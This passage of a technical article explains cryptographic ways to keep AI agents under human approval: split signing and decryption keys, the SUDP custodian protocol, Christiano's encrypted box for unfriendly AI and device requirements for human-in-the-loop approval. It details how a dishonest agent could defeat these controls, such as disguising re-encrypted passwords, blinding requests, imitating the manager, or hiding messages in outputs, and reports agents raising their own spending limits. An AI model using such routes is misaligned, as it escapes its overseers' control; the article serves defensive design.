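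Signing with two parties can be much faster. Laud and colleagues measured 18 milliseconds per signature, excluding network delay, for Split-ECDSA, their ECDSA counterpart to the Smart-ID scheme. Generating a key took 9 milliseconds, far less than for their split RSA. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid splitting an ECDSA key, although the team describes its code as a proof of concept. Split-ECDSA also has Smart-ID's PIN protection, which would again fail if the agent's server checked the PIN.

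### The flaws of 2023

Joint multiplication gives a dishonest party more ways to cheat than adding two numbers does. In August 2023, researchers at Fireblocks, which sells custody technology for digital assets, disclosed flaws they named BitForge in wallet software from more than a dozen providers. The software implemented three well-known threshold ECDSA protocols. The flaws let a co-signer that departed from the protocol learn the other signer's share. The same month, the security firm Verichains presented more flaws with the same effect.

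This is about the worst kind of flaw for a company that relies on a manager's phone, because the agent's server is the co-signer. Even if the manager reviewed every payment carefully and rejected the bad ones, the server could work out the share from the phone's responses and then sign alone.

Most of the repairs added checks that the software had left out. Each signer must send zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, that its encryption key has the proper form and that the hidden numbers it sends lie within the permitted range. The phone must verify these proofs itself before it answers. For one of the protocols, wallets also had to treat a failed signature as possible cheating and stop using the key, instead of trying again as some had done.

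If signing stops after a failure, a compromised agent could make a signature fail on purpose and leave the company without a working key. That is still better than losing control of the money. Newer protocols rely more on proofs, which also let honest signers identify who cheated, as Reis and Santos explain.

If the server already has the phone's share, updating the software doesn't help, and the company needs a new key. On a blockchain, this usually means moving all the assets to a new address before the agent moves them.

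### Why ML-DSA is harder still

ML-DSA looks at first like a return to Schnorr. In a presentation to NIST, Laud and colleagues break a signing attempt into a few steps. The signer picks a random secret *y*, multiplies it by a public matrix, and keeps only the high-order digits of the result. Hashing these digits together with the message gives a challenge *c*. The response is

*z* = *y* + *c* · *x*

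which is the Schnorr formula with lists of numbers in place of single numbers. The difference is that *x*, *y* and *z* must all be short, meaning that they consist of small numbers. Anyone can find long lists that fit the public key, and the security of the scheme depends on how hard it is to find short ones.

Additive shares of a small number aren't small. ML-DSA calculates modulo 8,380,417, so the number 2 might split into 5,000,000 and 3,380,419. Addition still works on shares like these, but taking the high-order digits doesn't, because the leading digits of 2 can't be worked out from the leading digits of its shares. The server and the phone have to compute that step jointly, on numbers that neither can see.

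Keeping the numbers short can also leak information about the key. Suppose *y* is a random number from −10 to 10 and *c* · *x* lies between −2 and 2. If the response is 12, *y* must have been 10 and *c* · *x* must have been 2, which reveals something about the key. The signer therefore discards any response outside the range from −8 to 8 and starts again with a new *y*. Every response inside that range is equally likely whatever *c* · *x* was, so it reveals nothing. A real response contains more than a thousand numbers, all of which have to pass such a check, so a signer typically needs four or five attempts.

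A signer with the whole key deletes a rejected response. With a split key, a rejected response could help a dishonest server work out the phone's share, so neither party may see the response until both know it has passed. The two parties have to compare a hidden sum with a limit and reveal the sum only if it falls within the limit.

### Trilithium

Dufka, Kravtšenko and colleagues (2025) designed Trilithium to produce standard ML-DSA signatures with exactly two parties, called the server and the phone. The two parties do the hard steps with secure multiparty computation, a set of techniques for calculating with numbers that stay split between them. A third machine, the randomness provider, supplies random numbers that are related in ways that reduce the work these calculations take.

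The provider sees neither the message nor the key. It shares a short random seed with the phone and sends the server one message of about 55 to 96 MiB per attempt, depending on the security level. The phone doesn't have to download this. Each attempt also takes 14 round trips and 180 to 350 KiB of traffic between the phone and the server.

Laud and colleagues report a mean time of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds per signature on a fast network, with several attempts running in parallel. With a delay of 100 milliseconds between the parties, the mean rises to between 4.8 and 7.5 seconds. That would be far too slow for a web server that signs thousands of messages a minute, but a manager will usually need longer than that to compare a €40,000 payment with an invoice and check the account number, so the cryptography adds little to the total time. The bigger inconvenience is that the phone has to stay connected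 for all 14 round trips after the manager taps "approve", whereas with split RSA it only has to send one number.

The company also has to decide who runs the randomness provider. The security proof covers a dishonest server or a dishonest phone, and with some extra work a dishonest provider, but only one at a time. If the agent controlled both its server and the provider, the proof would no longer guarantee that the phone's share is safe. An outside firm should therefore run the provider, or it should at least run on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

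Computing the challenge is one of the simple steps. Trilithium does this in the open from the message and the high-order digits, so the phone can hash the full payment order itself, as it does in FROST.

### NIST's call and other designs

Other teams have found different ways to split ML-DSA. Mithril works for up to six signers and can divide an existing key, which is convenient, but someone may have kept a copy of the original. Quorus needs as little as 150 KB of traffic per signer for each signing attempt, but requires most signers to be honest. A server and a phone can't meet that condition alone, because if the server is dishonest, only half of the signers are honest. The company would need at least one more independent signer.

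Mithril, Quorus and Trilithium are candidates in NIST's call for threshold schemes, as is another ML-DSA design, TALUS. NIST finished the last of three rounds of preview talks in October 2026 and now lists 60 preview write-ups, at least eight of them for ECDSA. Teams that took part can submit full packages with a specification, open-source code and performance measurements. As of late November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines.

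Brandão and Peralta plan to follow the call with a period of public analysis and then a report, which may recommend further steps, but the call won't produce a standard by itself. A company that splits an ECDSA or ML-DSA key today has to choose a protocol without that analysis. The flaws of 2023 are a good reason to prefer one that outside experts have examined closely.

### Breaking the scheme without the share

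Splitting a key doesn't stop someone with a fast enough method from calculating the whole private key from the public key. They could then sign without the phone, however well it guarded its share. Two developments in late 2026 made this more than a theoretical concern, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) warns against confusing them.

One is a set of four papers that Anthropic published on November 30 about lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model found the results. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems ML-DSA relies on, and it beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than those in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that at standard sizes the algorithm would take far more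 computing power than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind ML-DSA uses.

The other development concerns cryptography already in wide use and looks more serious for split keys. On December 2, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some deployed systems. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and didn't name the algorithms. The National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and gave them a list of older algorithms to look for.

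That list includes Ed25519 and every ECDSA curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from it that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This is one cryptography engineer's reading, though browser makers have acted in line with it. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting website certificates that depend on an authority's key that uses P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Mozilla, which hasn't seen the discoveries either, assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system.

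If Valsorda is right, the weakened schemes include several of the most convenient to split. FROST often runs on Ed25519, and Laud and colleagues measured Split-ECDSA on P-256. Bitcoin and Ethereum use another 256-bit curve for ECDSA. The Block quotes a cryptographer as saying that Bitcoin and Ethereum were unaffected, but the cryptographer was discussing the lattice papers, two days before the NSA's advice.

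An ordinary AI agent at a supplier's customer is unlikely to have such an attack today. But the company may use its signing key for years, and Valsorda expects attacks to improve. Until ML-DSA is available, Valsorda suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys or ECDSA on P-384. If the bank accepts RSA, the company can use the scheme that is easiest to split. A company that pays on a blockchain has to wait for the network to change its rules.

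Some networks may skip ML-DSA. The Block reports that Ethereum researcher Justin Drake saw the lattice papers as support for Bitcoin and Ethereum's plans to rely only on hash functions. Hash-based signatures have no sums or products to divide between a server and a phone, so splitting them takes different techniques. NIST's list has two proposals for hash-based signatures, Haystack and TALH.

In recommendations quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the review group also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. A bank might require both an RSA and an ML-DSA signature on every payment. At first, splitting only the RSA key would be enough to make the manager's phone necessary. But if someone later broke RSA, an agent with the whole ML-DSA key on its server could produce both signatures without the phone, so the company should split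 both keys.

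## Splitting a decryption key so that a secret stays closed until review

Keeping an AI agent's payment orders encrypted until the finance manager approves them would not restrain the agent, because the agent wrote the orders. It already has the amount and the account number, and it can send the same text elsewhere whether or not anyone decrypts the encrypted copy. However, the agent doesn't have the signature and can't compute it from the contents of the order.

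A split decryption key can withhold something from an agent only if the agent has never seen it. One example is the password for a supplier's portal, encrypted on a computer that the agent can't read. If the agent has used the password before, the company has to change it first. The key can also withhold a confidential file or the output of a program that ran on encrypted data.

A manager using a split signing key approves one action at a time, but using a split decryption key to open a secret gives the agent information that the company can't take back. If the agent reads a password to download one invoice, it can log in again the next day and order goods, until someone changes the password. A split key is therefore not enough to control how a password is used. The decrypted password also has to go to a custodian that uses it once, rather than to the agent.

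### Two-party ElGamal decryption

In ElGamal encryption, the private key is an exponent *x* and the public key is *y* = *g*^*x*. To encrypt a message *m*, the sender picks a random number *r* and sends two numbers:

*u* = *g*^*r* and *c* = *m* · *y*^*r*

Here *u* is the starting number from the earlier ElGamal example, and *y*^*r* is the factor, or mask, that hides the message. The private key recovers the mask because *u*^*x* = *g*^(*r* · *x*) = *y*^*r*, and dividing *c* by the mask gives *m*. If *x* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, the two partial results multiply to the mask:

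*u*^*x*₁ · *u*^*x*₂ = *u*^*x* = *y*^*r*

This example uses *g* = 2 modulo 23, as in the Schnorr example, so exponents are taken modulo 11. The agent's server holds the key share 3 and the manager's phone holds the key share 4, so the private key is their sum, 7. The public key is 2^7 = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The number 3 also stands for the portal password, and the IT administrator who encrypts it picks *r* = 5.

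- The administrator computes 2 to the power 5, which leaves 9, and 13 to the power 5, which leaves 4. Multiplying the message by this mask gives 12, so the ciphertext is (9, 12).
- The server raises 9 to the power 3 and gets 729, which leaves 16.
- The phone raises 9 to the power 4 and gets 6,561, which leaves 6.
- The product of 16 and 6 is 96, which leaves 4. This is the mask, and 12 divided by 4 is 3.

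The administrator needed only the public key, so the company can seal a new password without involving the manager. The random *r* also protects short secrets. An agent that tried to find a sealed four-digit PIN by encrypting all 10,000 possible PINs with the public key and comparing the results would also have to guess *r*, because changing *r* changes the result. For example, encrypting the message 3 again with *r* = 2 gives (4, 1) instead of (9, 12).

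Secrets are often too long for a single ElGamal message. In that case, the sender encrypts the secret with a symmetric cipher, using a random key, and encrypts that key with ElGamal.

### Letting the phone read first

If the phone sends its 6 as soon as a request arrives, the server can open the message immediately, and the manager's decision comes too late. A safer order gives the phone the content first:

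1. The server sends the phone the ciphertext (9, 12) and its own partial result, 16.
2. The phone computes 6, multiplies it by 16 to get the mask, and opens the message.
3. The manager reads the message on the phone.
4. If the manager approves, the phone sends the 6 to the server. If not, the server still has only the 16, which it could compute anyway.

This works well for content that the manager can judge, such as a confidential report. For a credential such as a password, the phone has to show what the agent plans to do, because reading the password doesn't help anyone decide whether the agent should use it.

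The phone must also check the server's partial result. Suppose the server sends 1 instead of 16. The phone computes a mask of 6 and divides 12 by it, so the manager sees the message 2 and approves it. When the phone sends its 6, the server combines it with the real 16 and decrypts the real message, 3. Sending the 2 instead of the 6 wouldn't help, because the server could reverse the effect of its substitution and recover the 3.

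One remedy is for the server to send a zero-knowledge proof that it used its real share. The phone can check this proof against the server's part of the public key, 2^3 = 8. If the message is a key for a longer file, encrypting the file with a cipher that detects tampering also helps, because the wrong key will fail to open the file.

### Why ciphertexts need a proof of correct construction

Anyone can alter an ElGamal ciphertext without opening it. Suppose the manager would refuse to open the password in (9, 12). The agent picks the exponent 2 and multiplies 9 by 2² and 12 by 13². The result is (13, 4), which is what the administrator would have produced with *r* = 7. It contains the same password but looks unrelated to the original.

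The agent can now describe (13, 4) as a supplier's price list and ask the phone for a partial result. If the phone opens the message first, the agent can disguise the contents too. It multiplies the second number by 4 to get (13, 16), so the manager sees 12 instead of 3. After the approval, the agent divides 12 by 4 to recover the password, 3.

To prevent this, the phone can require every ciphertext to come with a zero-knowledge proof that its maker knows *r*. The administrator chose 5 as *r*, so they can produce this proof. The agent knows it added 2 to the exponent but not what the exponent was before, so it can't produce a proof for (13, 4). The proof can also cover a label, such as "portal password, for orders only", which stops the agent from attaching the old ciphertext to a new description.

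The phone has to check the proof before computing anything with its share. A valid proof shows only that someone built the ciphertext from scratch. The content could still be harmful, or different from what the label describes.

### SplitKey's decryption scheme

Laud and colleagues combine threshold ElGamal with proofs of this kind in Split-decryption, part of the SplitKey family. They see it as a possible alternative to phones' secure chips for people who keep encrypted credentials and want to present one to a service. The person's phone starts the process and checks the proofs. A server then applies its share of the key, and the phone applies its own last, so the phone reads the content first.

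For a 32-byte message, the length of a typical encryption key, the phone's part of the computation took 117 milliseconds and the server's took 39, excluding network delay. Encryption took 225 milliseconds and produced a 3,758-byte ciphertext. The ciphertext doesn't follow any standard format, but this matters less than it would for a signature because no bank has to process it.

The scheme also prevents the server from finding out which credential the person is opening. This protects the person's privacy in SplitKey, but it would defeat the manager's review if the agent's server started the request and the phone responded. The toy numbers show how:

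- The agent's server raises the 9 from the ciphertext to a random power, 5, and sends the result, 8.
- The phone raises 8 to the power 4, its share, and returns 2.
- The server raises 2 to the power 9, which cancels the 5 because 5 · 9 = 45 leaves 1 modulo 11. It gets 6, the phone's partial result for the password.

The phone received only the 8, which could have come from any other ciphertext. The manager would have had nothing to review.

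The company could leave out this step, known as blinding. That would also simplify the proofs, because Laud and colleagues chose special proofs that the phone can blind along with the ciphertext. Alternatively, the agent could send the ciphertext to the phone and let the phone start the decryption, as in the original design. The phone would then read first, but the agent's server would check the PIN, which would bring back the weakness described earlier for Smart-ID.

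### SUDP: using a secret without giving it to the agent

Neither change controls what happens to a password after the manager agrees to open it. In most agent systems, the agent gets the password or an access token and can keep using it. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call this "authorization by exposure". They want the agent to cause an approved operation without gaining reusable authority, which they define as the ability to cause more than one operation. An access token that the service accepts repeatedly counts as reusable authority even if the agent never sees the password.

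The Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) places a custodian between the agent and the service. The custodian holds encrypted secrets, and the manager's authenticator supplies the key that opens them. An authenticator is a protected module in a phone or security key that holds passkeys, the credentials many websites now accept instead of passwords. Neither the custodian nor the authenticator can open the secrets alone, although SUDP doesn't divide a key by arithmetic as ElGamal does.

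The protocol uses a chain of keys, each of which opens the next:

| Key or secret | Where it is | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticator's internal key | In the authenticator, which never releases it | Turns a public random value, the salt, into a secret value |
| Wrapping key | The phone derives it from that secret value and sends it to the custodian | Unwraps the state key |
| State key | With the custodian, in wrapped form | Decrypts the stored secrets |
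| Portal password | With the custodian, among the encrypted secrets | Logs in to the supplier's portal |

The layers make changes easier. The custodian can add a second manager's passkey by storing another wrapped copy of the state key, without asking every other manager to take part.

Suppose the agent wants to order €12,000 worth of parts through the portal:

1. The agent makes its usual call to the portal, with a reference in place of the password. Software outside the agent's control rewrites the call in a fixed format, which lists the action and its details, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many uses it allows.
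2. The custodian generates a random one-time token that expires within minutes. It sends the token to the phone with the request and the salt.
3. The phone shows the order to the manager. If the manager approves it and unlocks the passkey, the authenticator signs a digest of the request and the token. In the same step, it turns the salt into the secret value, and the phone derives the wrapping key.
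4. The phone encrypts the request, the token, the signature and the wrapping key for the custodian and sends them.
5. The custodian deletes the token from its list, so nobody can use it again. It recomputes the digest from the request it received and checks the signature and the expiry time.
6. The custodian unwraps the state key, decrypts the password, places the order and returns only the result to the agent.

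The signed digest is H(label, token, H(request)), where H is a hash function and the label identifies the protocol. Because the digest covers the request, the agent can't change the order after the approval. This protects only the details that the fixed format includes. If the format left out the delivery address, the agent could choose the address after the manager had approved the order.

The agent can carry the encrypted message in step 4 from the phone to the custodian but cannot read it. The phone must have the custodian's genuine public key, because if the agent substituted its own, it could decrypt the wrapping key. Yu and colleagues suggest installing a trusted key on the phone at registration or scanning a QR code from a console that the manager trusts.

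### SUDP's seven security properties

Yu and colleagues list seven properties and argue that any solution needs at least the first four, which deal with an attacker who controls the agent and the network. The other three concern attacks on the custodian.

| Property | Requirement | Does SUDP meet it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to the person's approval | Yes |
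| Operation binding | An approval works only for the operation the person approved | Yes |
| Use boundedness | Operations stay within the approved time and number of uses | Yes |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent doesn't get the secret | Yes |
| Confidentiality under storage breach | A copy of the custodian's stored data doesn't reveal the secret | Yes |
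| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | Reading the custodian's memory during an operation doesn't reveal the secret | No |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period gives no access in another | Yes, if the service cancels old secrets |

Yu and colleagues prove these results by hand, under standard cryptographic assumptions, and leave computer-checked analysis to future work. They also rated ten other approaches against the same list of properties, and none met all of the first four. Credential proxies such as Aegis and IronClaw keep the secret away from the agent but don't tie an approval to one operation. Delegation schemes such as SAGA verify who gave permission but leave the agent with a reusable token. The team chose the criteria and designed its protocol around them, so its top score is unsurprising.

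SUDP fails the memory test because the custodian has to decrypt the whole collection of stored secrets to use one password. An attacker who can read its memory at that moment could take all of them. Yu and colleagues recommend running the custodian in hardware that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine.

The custodian could also misuse what the phone sends it. The wrapping key stays the same between approvals until someone changes the stored data or replaces the keys, so the phone sends something closer to a share than a partial result. An honest custodian erases the key after use, but a dishonest one could keep it and open the secrets again without the manager. The custodian therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, because running it on the agent's own server would undo the protection after the first approval.

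Threshold ElGamal could limit the damage if the administrator encrypted each password separately. The phone could then send a partial result that decrypted only the password the custodian needed. The custodian would still see that password, because the portal requires it.

The agent might also gain authority from the result of an approved operation. For example, a portal may return a session cookie after a login that works for the rest of the day, or display a new access key on the page the agent requested. SUDP guarantees only that the custodian doesn't return the stored secrets themselves. The company has to decide what else the custodian should remove from the response.

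SUDP also lets the manager give a standing approval, which can be used any number of times until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for routine tasks such as reading an inbox. The custodian then keeps the wrapping key until the approval expires. A standing approval to read mail is probably reasonable, but one to order parts would let the agent place orders that nobody had reviewed.

The protocol itself adds very little delay. In the team's tests, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds and a direct call took 0.45, so SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds. The programs ran on one machine with a simulated authenticator, and the figure excludes the time a person takes to read and approve a request.

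### Christiano's cryptographic box

An agent's computer may also be unable to read the result of a calculation it runs on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) extends the encrypted arithmetic used for split ECDSA signatures to programs of any kind. The computer handles only ciphertexts, and nobody can read the output without the decryption key.

Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed that operators encrypt a dangerous AI's program, run it on a computer isolated from the key, and keep all its output encrypted. If the AI could detectably affect the outside world, an observer could use that effect to distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the AI can't get a message out or otherwise influence anything until someone decrypts its output.

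Christiano imagined asking the AI to write a second AI that people could prove to be "friendly", meaning that its goals are good for humanity. The operators would test the second AI while it was still encrypted, then decrypt a single bit to learn whether it had passed. If it had, they would run it under encryption too and decrypt only its output.

Whoever holds the key to such a box has a great deal of power. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) argues that this could be as dangerous as the AI, and describes splitting the key so that several countries or institutions must agree to decrypt anything. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes a split key for the AI's input as well as its output. The holders would watch for bad behavior and, if they saw any, destroy enough key shares to cut off communication. The AI might keep running, but nobody could give it a readable instruction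 or read its answer.

Committees already do this on a smaller scale. Many blockchain systems that compute on encrypted data rely on committees to manage the keys and decrypt results, according to *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*

The key holders would also need to know what they were decrypting. The IT administrator could prove knowledge of *r* because they made the ciphertext from scratch. Nobody can give the same proof for the output of a homomorphic computation. A dishonest operator could submit the encrypted AI itself and claim it was the AI's answer to a question. So the holders would need separate evidence that the ciphertext came from the agreed program and had passed the agreed test.

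### The cost of running an AI under encryption

*FHE Can't Save Us* considers encrypting an AI system's whole development process, including training. It estimates that homomorphic encryption requires 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as working on unencrypted data, and describes a reduction below 10 to 100 times as unlikely, even with specialized chips and several breakthroughs. Companies would have little reason to accept this overhead to restrict a product they want to sell.

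Running a finished model takes much less computation than training one, and recent results are better than the post's estimates might suggest. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Reading the prompt took 94.5 seconds on one H100 graphics processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. A single H100 needs roughly a hundredth of a second without encryption, so encryption still makes this step around 10,000 times slower. The model must then write its answer one token at a time, a step that *Cachemir* (2026) aims to speed up.

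A box for a dangerous AI would need more computation than these figures suggest. You et al. encrypt the prompt to protect the user's privacy but leave the model's weights unencrypted, so the operator has a usable copy of the model and could run it outside the box. Preventing that would require keeping the weights encrypted too, and every multiplication involving them would then take more computation.

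*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) suggests splitting the AI's program into shares with Shamir's 2-of-3 method and having three computers run the program on those shares. This method doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve, whereas homomorphic encryption relies on lattice problems related to those behind ML-DSA. The protected version was only three times slower than the ordinary one in a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation.

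That number is little help in estimating the resources needed to run a language model. All three sets of shares were on the same machine, so the demonstration avoided network delays. The post recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometer apart to prevent accidental leaks, and they would have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. If any two of them leaked their shares to each other, the secrecy would be lost.

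Christiano has since become skeptical of the idea. In a comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he wrote that even a tenfold slowdown seemed like too much. He also expected companies to widely deploy AI systems, which would then have many ways to cause trouble, well before an AI in such a restricted box could do anything transformative.

### What a reader could verify

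Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to decide whether the output was safe to open. A commenter on the 2010 post argued that the proof methods then under discussion could not verify a finished AI handed over by a hostile superintelligence, because they were designed to preserve good intentions while trusted people built the system. Checking a hostile system's work would take much stronger methods. In reply, a defender of the proposal agreed that the weak point was the friendliness test, not the encryption.

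The box makes more sense for questions whose answers a computer can check. If the operators ask for a mathematical proof, a simple program can verify it under encryption, and the key holders can open the proof only if it passes. Christiano added this use to the post after readers objected that certifying friendliness would be extremely difficult. If there were many valid proofs, the AI could still hide a message in its choice among them. Asking for an answer with only one correct form would reduce this risk.

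Plans, legal advice and most computer programs are harder to check automatically, so a person would have to read them. Commenters on the post discussed asking the AI for a textbook on how to build a friendly AI. The textbook might contain a subtle error that its readers missed, or persuade them to do something harmful. A key holder would realize this only after reading it.

A company's invoice agent is a poor fit for the box in any case. It searches for suppliers, sends emails and logs in to portals all day, and each of these messages must leave the box in readable form. The key holders would have to approve every one or let a program decrypt them automatically. A more practical approach is to let the agent run normally and withhold the password or signature it needs for the actions that matter.

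## What the human's device must be able to do

Keeping a share of the signing key on the finance manager's phone restrains the agent only if the agent can't make the phone use that share without the manager. This is hard to guarantee when the agent controls the computer the manager uses for email and the bank's website. Breckenridge and colleagues worked out which devices still make the manager's approval necessary in that situation. They call the goal *inalienable human-in-the-loop* (I-HITL), meaning nobody can take the person out of the decision.

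In that setting, the device has a complete signing key of its own, and the bank treats the device's signature as proof of approval. Most of the reasoning also applies to a device that holds a share of a split key. The main difference is that someone has to check the device when the company creates the split key, because the bank can't check it later.

### The parties and their channels

The model starts with a person, a computer that the agent controls, and a service that acts on approved requests. In the payment example, these are the finance manager, the manager's office computer and the bank. The bank is honest and carries out exactly the requests it has accepted, while the agent can change anything the computer displays or sends. A fourth party, the trusted entity, is outside the agent's control. It is usually a phone or a hardware wallet, but a visit to a bank branch could serve the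 same purpose.

The parties communicate over four kinds of channel:

| Channel | Can the agent read messages? | Can the agent forge messages? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes, but only by sending messages of its own |
| Secure | No | No |

The agent can delay or block messages on all four, so no device can guarantee that an approved payment reaches the bank.

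A protocol needs two properties. *Completeness* means that if everyone follows the protocol and the manager approves a payment, the bank accepts it. *Approval-binding* means that the bank accepts a payment only if the manager saw a request for that exact payment and approved it. This must hold whatever the agent does, even if it opens many requests at once. Neither property is enough alone, because a bank could satisfy completeness by accepting every payment or approval-binding by rejecting every payment.

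These definitions don't cover reuse of an approval. If the manager approves "€40,000 to this account" once, the agent could submit the same approval twice. Each payment order therefore needs a unique number, and the bank has to reject numbers that have already been used. The model also leaves out how carefully the manager reads a request.

### Why the office computer is not enough

Suppose the manager has no separate device, so everything between the manager and the bank passes through the office computer. Breckenridge and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that no complete protocol is then approval-binding. The idea is that the agent can imitate the manager:

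1. The bank sends an approval request to the office computer.
2. The agent hides the request from the manager and gives it to a program that follows the manager's part of the protocol.
3. The agent sets the program's decision to "yes" and sends the answer to the bank.
4. The bank receives exactly the messages that a real approval would have produced. Completeness requires it to accept them, so it pays.

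The imitation works because the manager and the bank start with no shared secret, and any secret they agree on later passes through the computer. The manager could collect a password from a bank branch, but the branch would then be a trusted entity. The password wouldn't protect even one payment, because once the manager typed it into the computer, the agent could attach it to a different payment.

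One-time codes sent by email have the same weakness. Breckenridge and colleagues found that AI agents with access to the inbox often used the codes to raise their own spending limits.

### The two links a device must protect

Adding a phone creates two new links, one between the manager and the phone and one between the phone and the bank. Theorem 7 states that a complete, approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both links meet a condition:

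- **Manager and phone:** either the phone can show the manager something the agent can't read, or the manager can give the phone an input the agent can't forge.
- **Phone and bank:** either the bank can send the phone something the agent can't read, or the phone can send the bank something the agent can't forge.

If the link to the manager fails, the agent reads what the phone displays, forges the manager's answer, and gets a genuine signature from the phone. If the link to the bank fails, the agent runs an imitation of the phone's software and registers the imitation's key with the bank, so the real phone plays no part in the payments even if it works perfectly.

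To show that the conditions are sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues construct a protocol for each case. In the simplest way to register the phone, it generates a key pair and sends the public key to the bank over an authentic channel. If only the channel from the bank to the phone is confidential, the bank can send the phone a temporary signing key. The phone signs its own new public key with this temporary key, and the bank accepts no other public key.

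The manager can also approve a payment in two ways. If the agent can't forge the manager's input, the manager confirms the payment on the phone and the phone signs it. If the agent can't read the phone's display, the phone can show the payment with a random code, which the manager types into the office computer. The phone signs when the computer returns the right code. The agent sees the code only after the manager has decided to approve the payment, and the code works only for that payment.

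### Displays and buttons

A display is trusted if the agent can't show the manager a request that appears to come from the device. A browser window isn't trusted, because the agent can copy its appearance exactly. A trusted display, such as a phone screen, may still not be private, because accessibility services, which AI agents often use to operate other apps, can read the screen.

The same services can tap and type, so a tap on the touchscreen of a device the agent controls doesn't prove that a person made it. A trusted input needs hardware that software can't operate, such as the buttons on a hardware wallet or a fingerprint sensor connected directly to a secure chip. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from the iPhone's side button to the chip that protects its keys. Apple designed the link so that even software with full control of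 the operating system can't fake a press, and uses it to confirm Apple Pay purchases.

The device needs a trusted display to establish what the manager agreed to, because a button press shows only that they agreed. Many companies use security keys, small USB devices with a button but no screen. The agent could show a €40,000 payment on the office computer and send the security key a €90,000 one, so the manager's touch would approve the wrong payment. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for giving agents hardware-protected keys, adds that most desktop operating systems can't provide evidence of which program requested a signature.

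This also affects SUDP, the protocol in which a custodian uses a password after the manager approves the operation with a passkey. If the manager's passkey is on a security key without a screen and the request appears on the agent's computer, the custodian can't verify that the manager saw the operation it is about to perform.

A trusted keypad can make up for an untrusted display. If the manager types the amount and account number into the device, the device has the details the manager intended, whatever the office computer shows. This is safe, but it is tedious for long account numbers and impractical for a software release.

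### Attested and encumbered keys

The bank also needs to know that the key it registers belongs to a real device, which it can check through attestation. The device's maker installs a key used to certify other keys generated inside the device, and the bank follows a chain of signed certificates back to the maker's root key.

The bank should send a fresh random challenge and check that the attestation contains it, as Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* recommends. Otherwise the agent could reuse an old attestation. The bank should also check the maker's list of revoked keys, because anyone who has stolen an attestation key could use it to vouch for a signing key that exists only in ordinary software.

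Attestation can also show whether a key is encumbered, meaning that its own user can't extract it. Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of user. An honest manager may be able to copy the key but doesn't give the agent a copy. A delegating manager wants the agent to approve payments alone, perhaps because approving 50 invoices a day is tiresome.

If the key can be extracted from the device, the delegating manager can copy it to the agent's server. The bank then can't distinguish the agent's approvals from the manager's, and the manager can blame the agent for any payment that goes wrong. Breckenridge and colleagues call an I-HITL protocol *weak* if it is secure only when the person is honest, and *strong* if it is also secure when the person delegates.

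Strong I-HITL doesn't force the manager to read anything. The manager could build a machine to press the button, though the model rules this out by assuming that agents can't physically operate devices. Breckenridge and colleagues argue that building one would take considerable effort and that the manager could hardly deny knowing about it. Handing the device to a colleague is easier, and only a biometric check at every approval would prevent it.

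### Which devices qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues classified several existing products, along with their own phone app, Countersign:

| Device | Trusted display | Trusted input | Attested key | Encumbered key | I-HITL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
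| Ledger hardware wallet with a key from the recovery phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Countersign phone app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| World app, which proves that a user is a unique person | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | No | No | No |
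| Code by text message or email | No | No | No | No | No |

The two Ledger rows describe the same hardware. Ledger wallets normally derive their keys from a recovery phrase, which the owner writes down so they can recover their money if they lose the wallet. The owner can also type that phrase into software the agent controls. A purpose-built app could use a key that never leaves the wallet, but the apps Ledger currently ships don't work this way.

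Six-digit codes from an authenticator app meet none of these requirements. The app never displays the payment, and a code is valid for any payment in the same short period. During setup, the computer shows the secret that generates the codes as a QR code, which the agent can copy.

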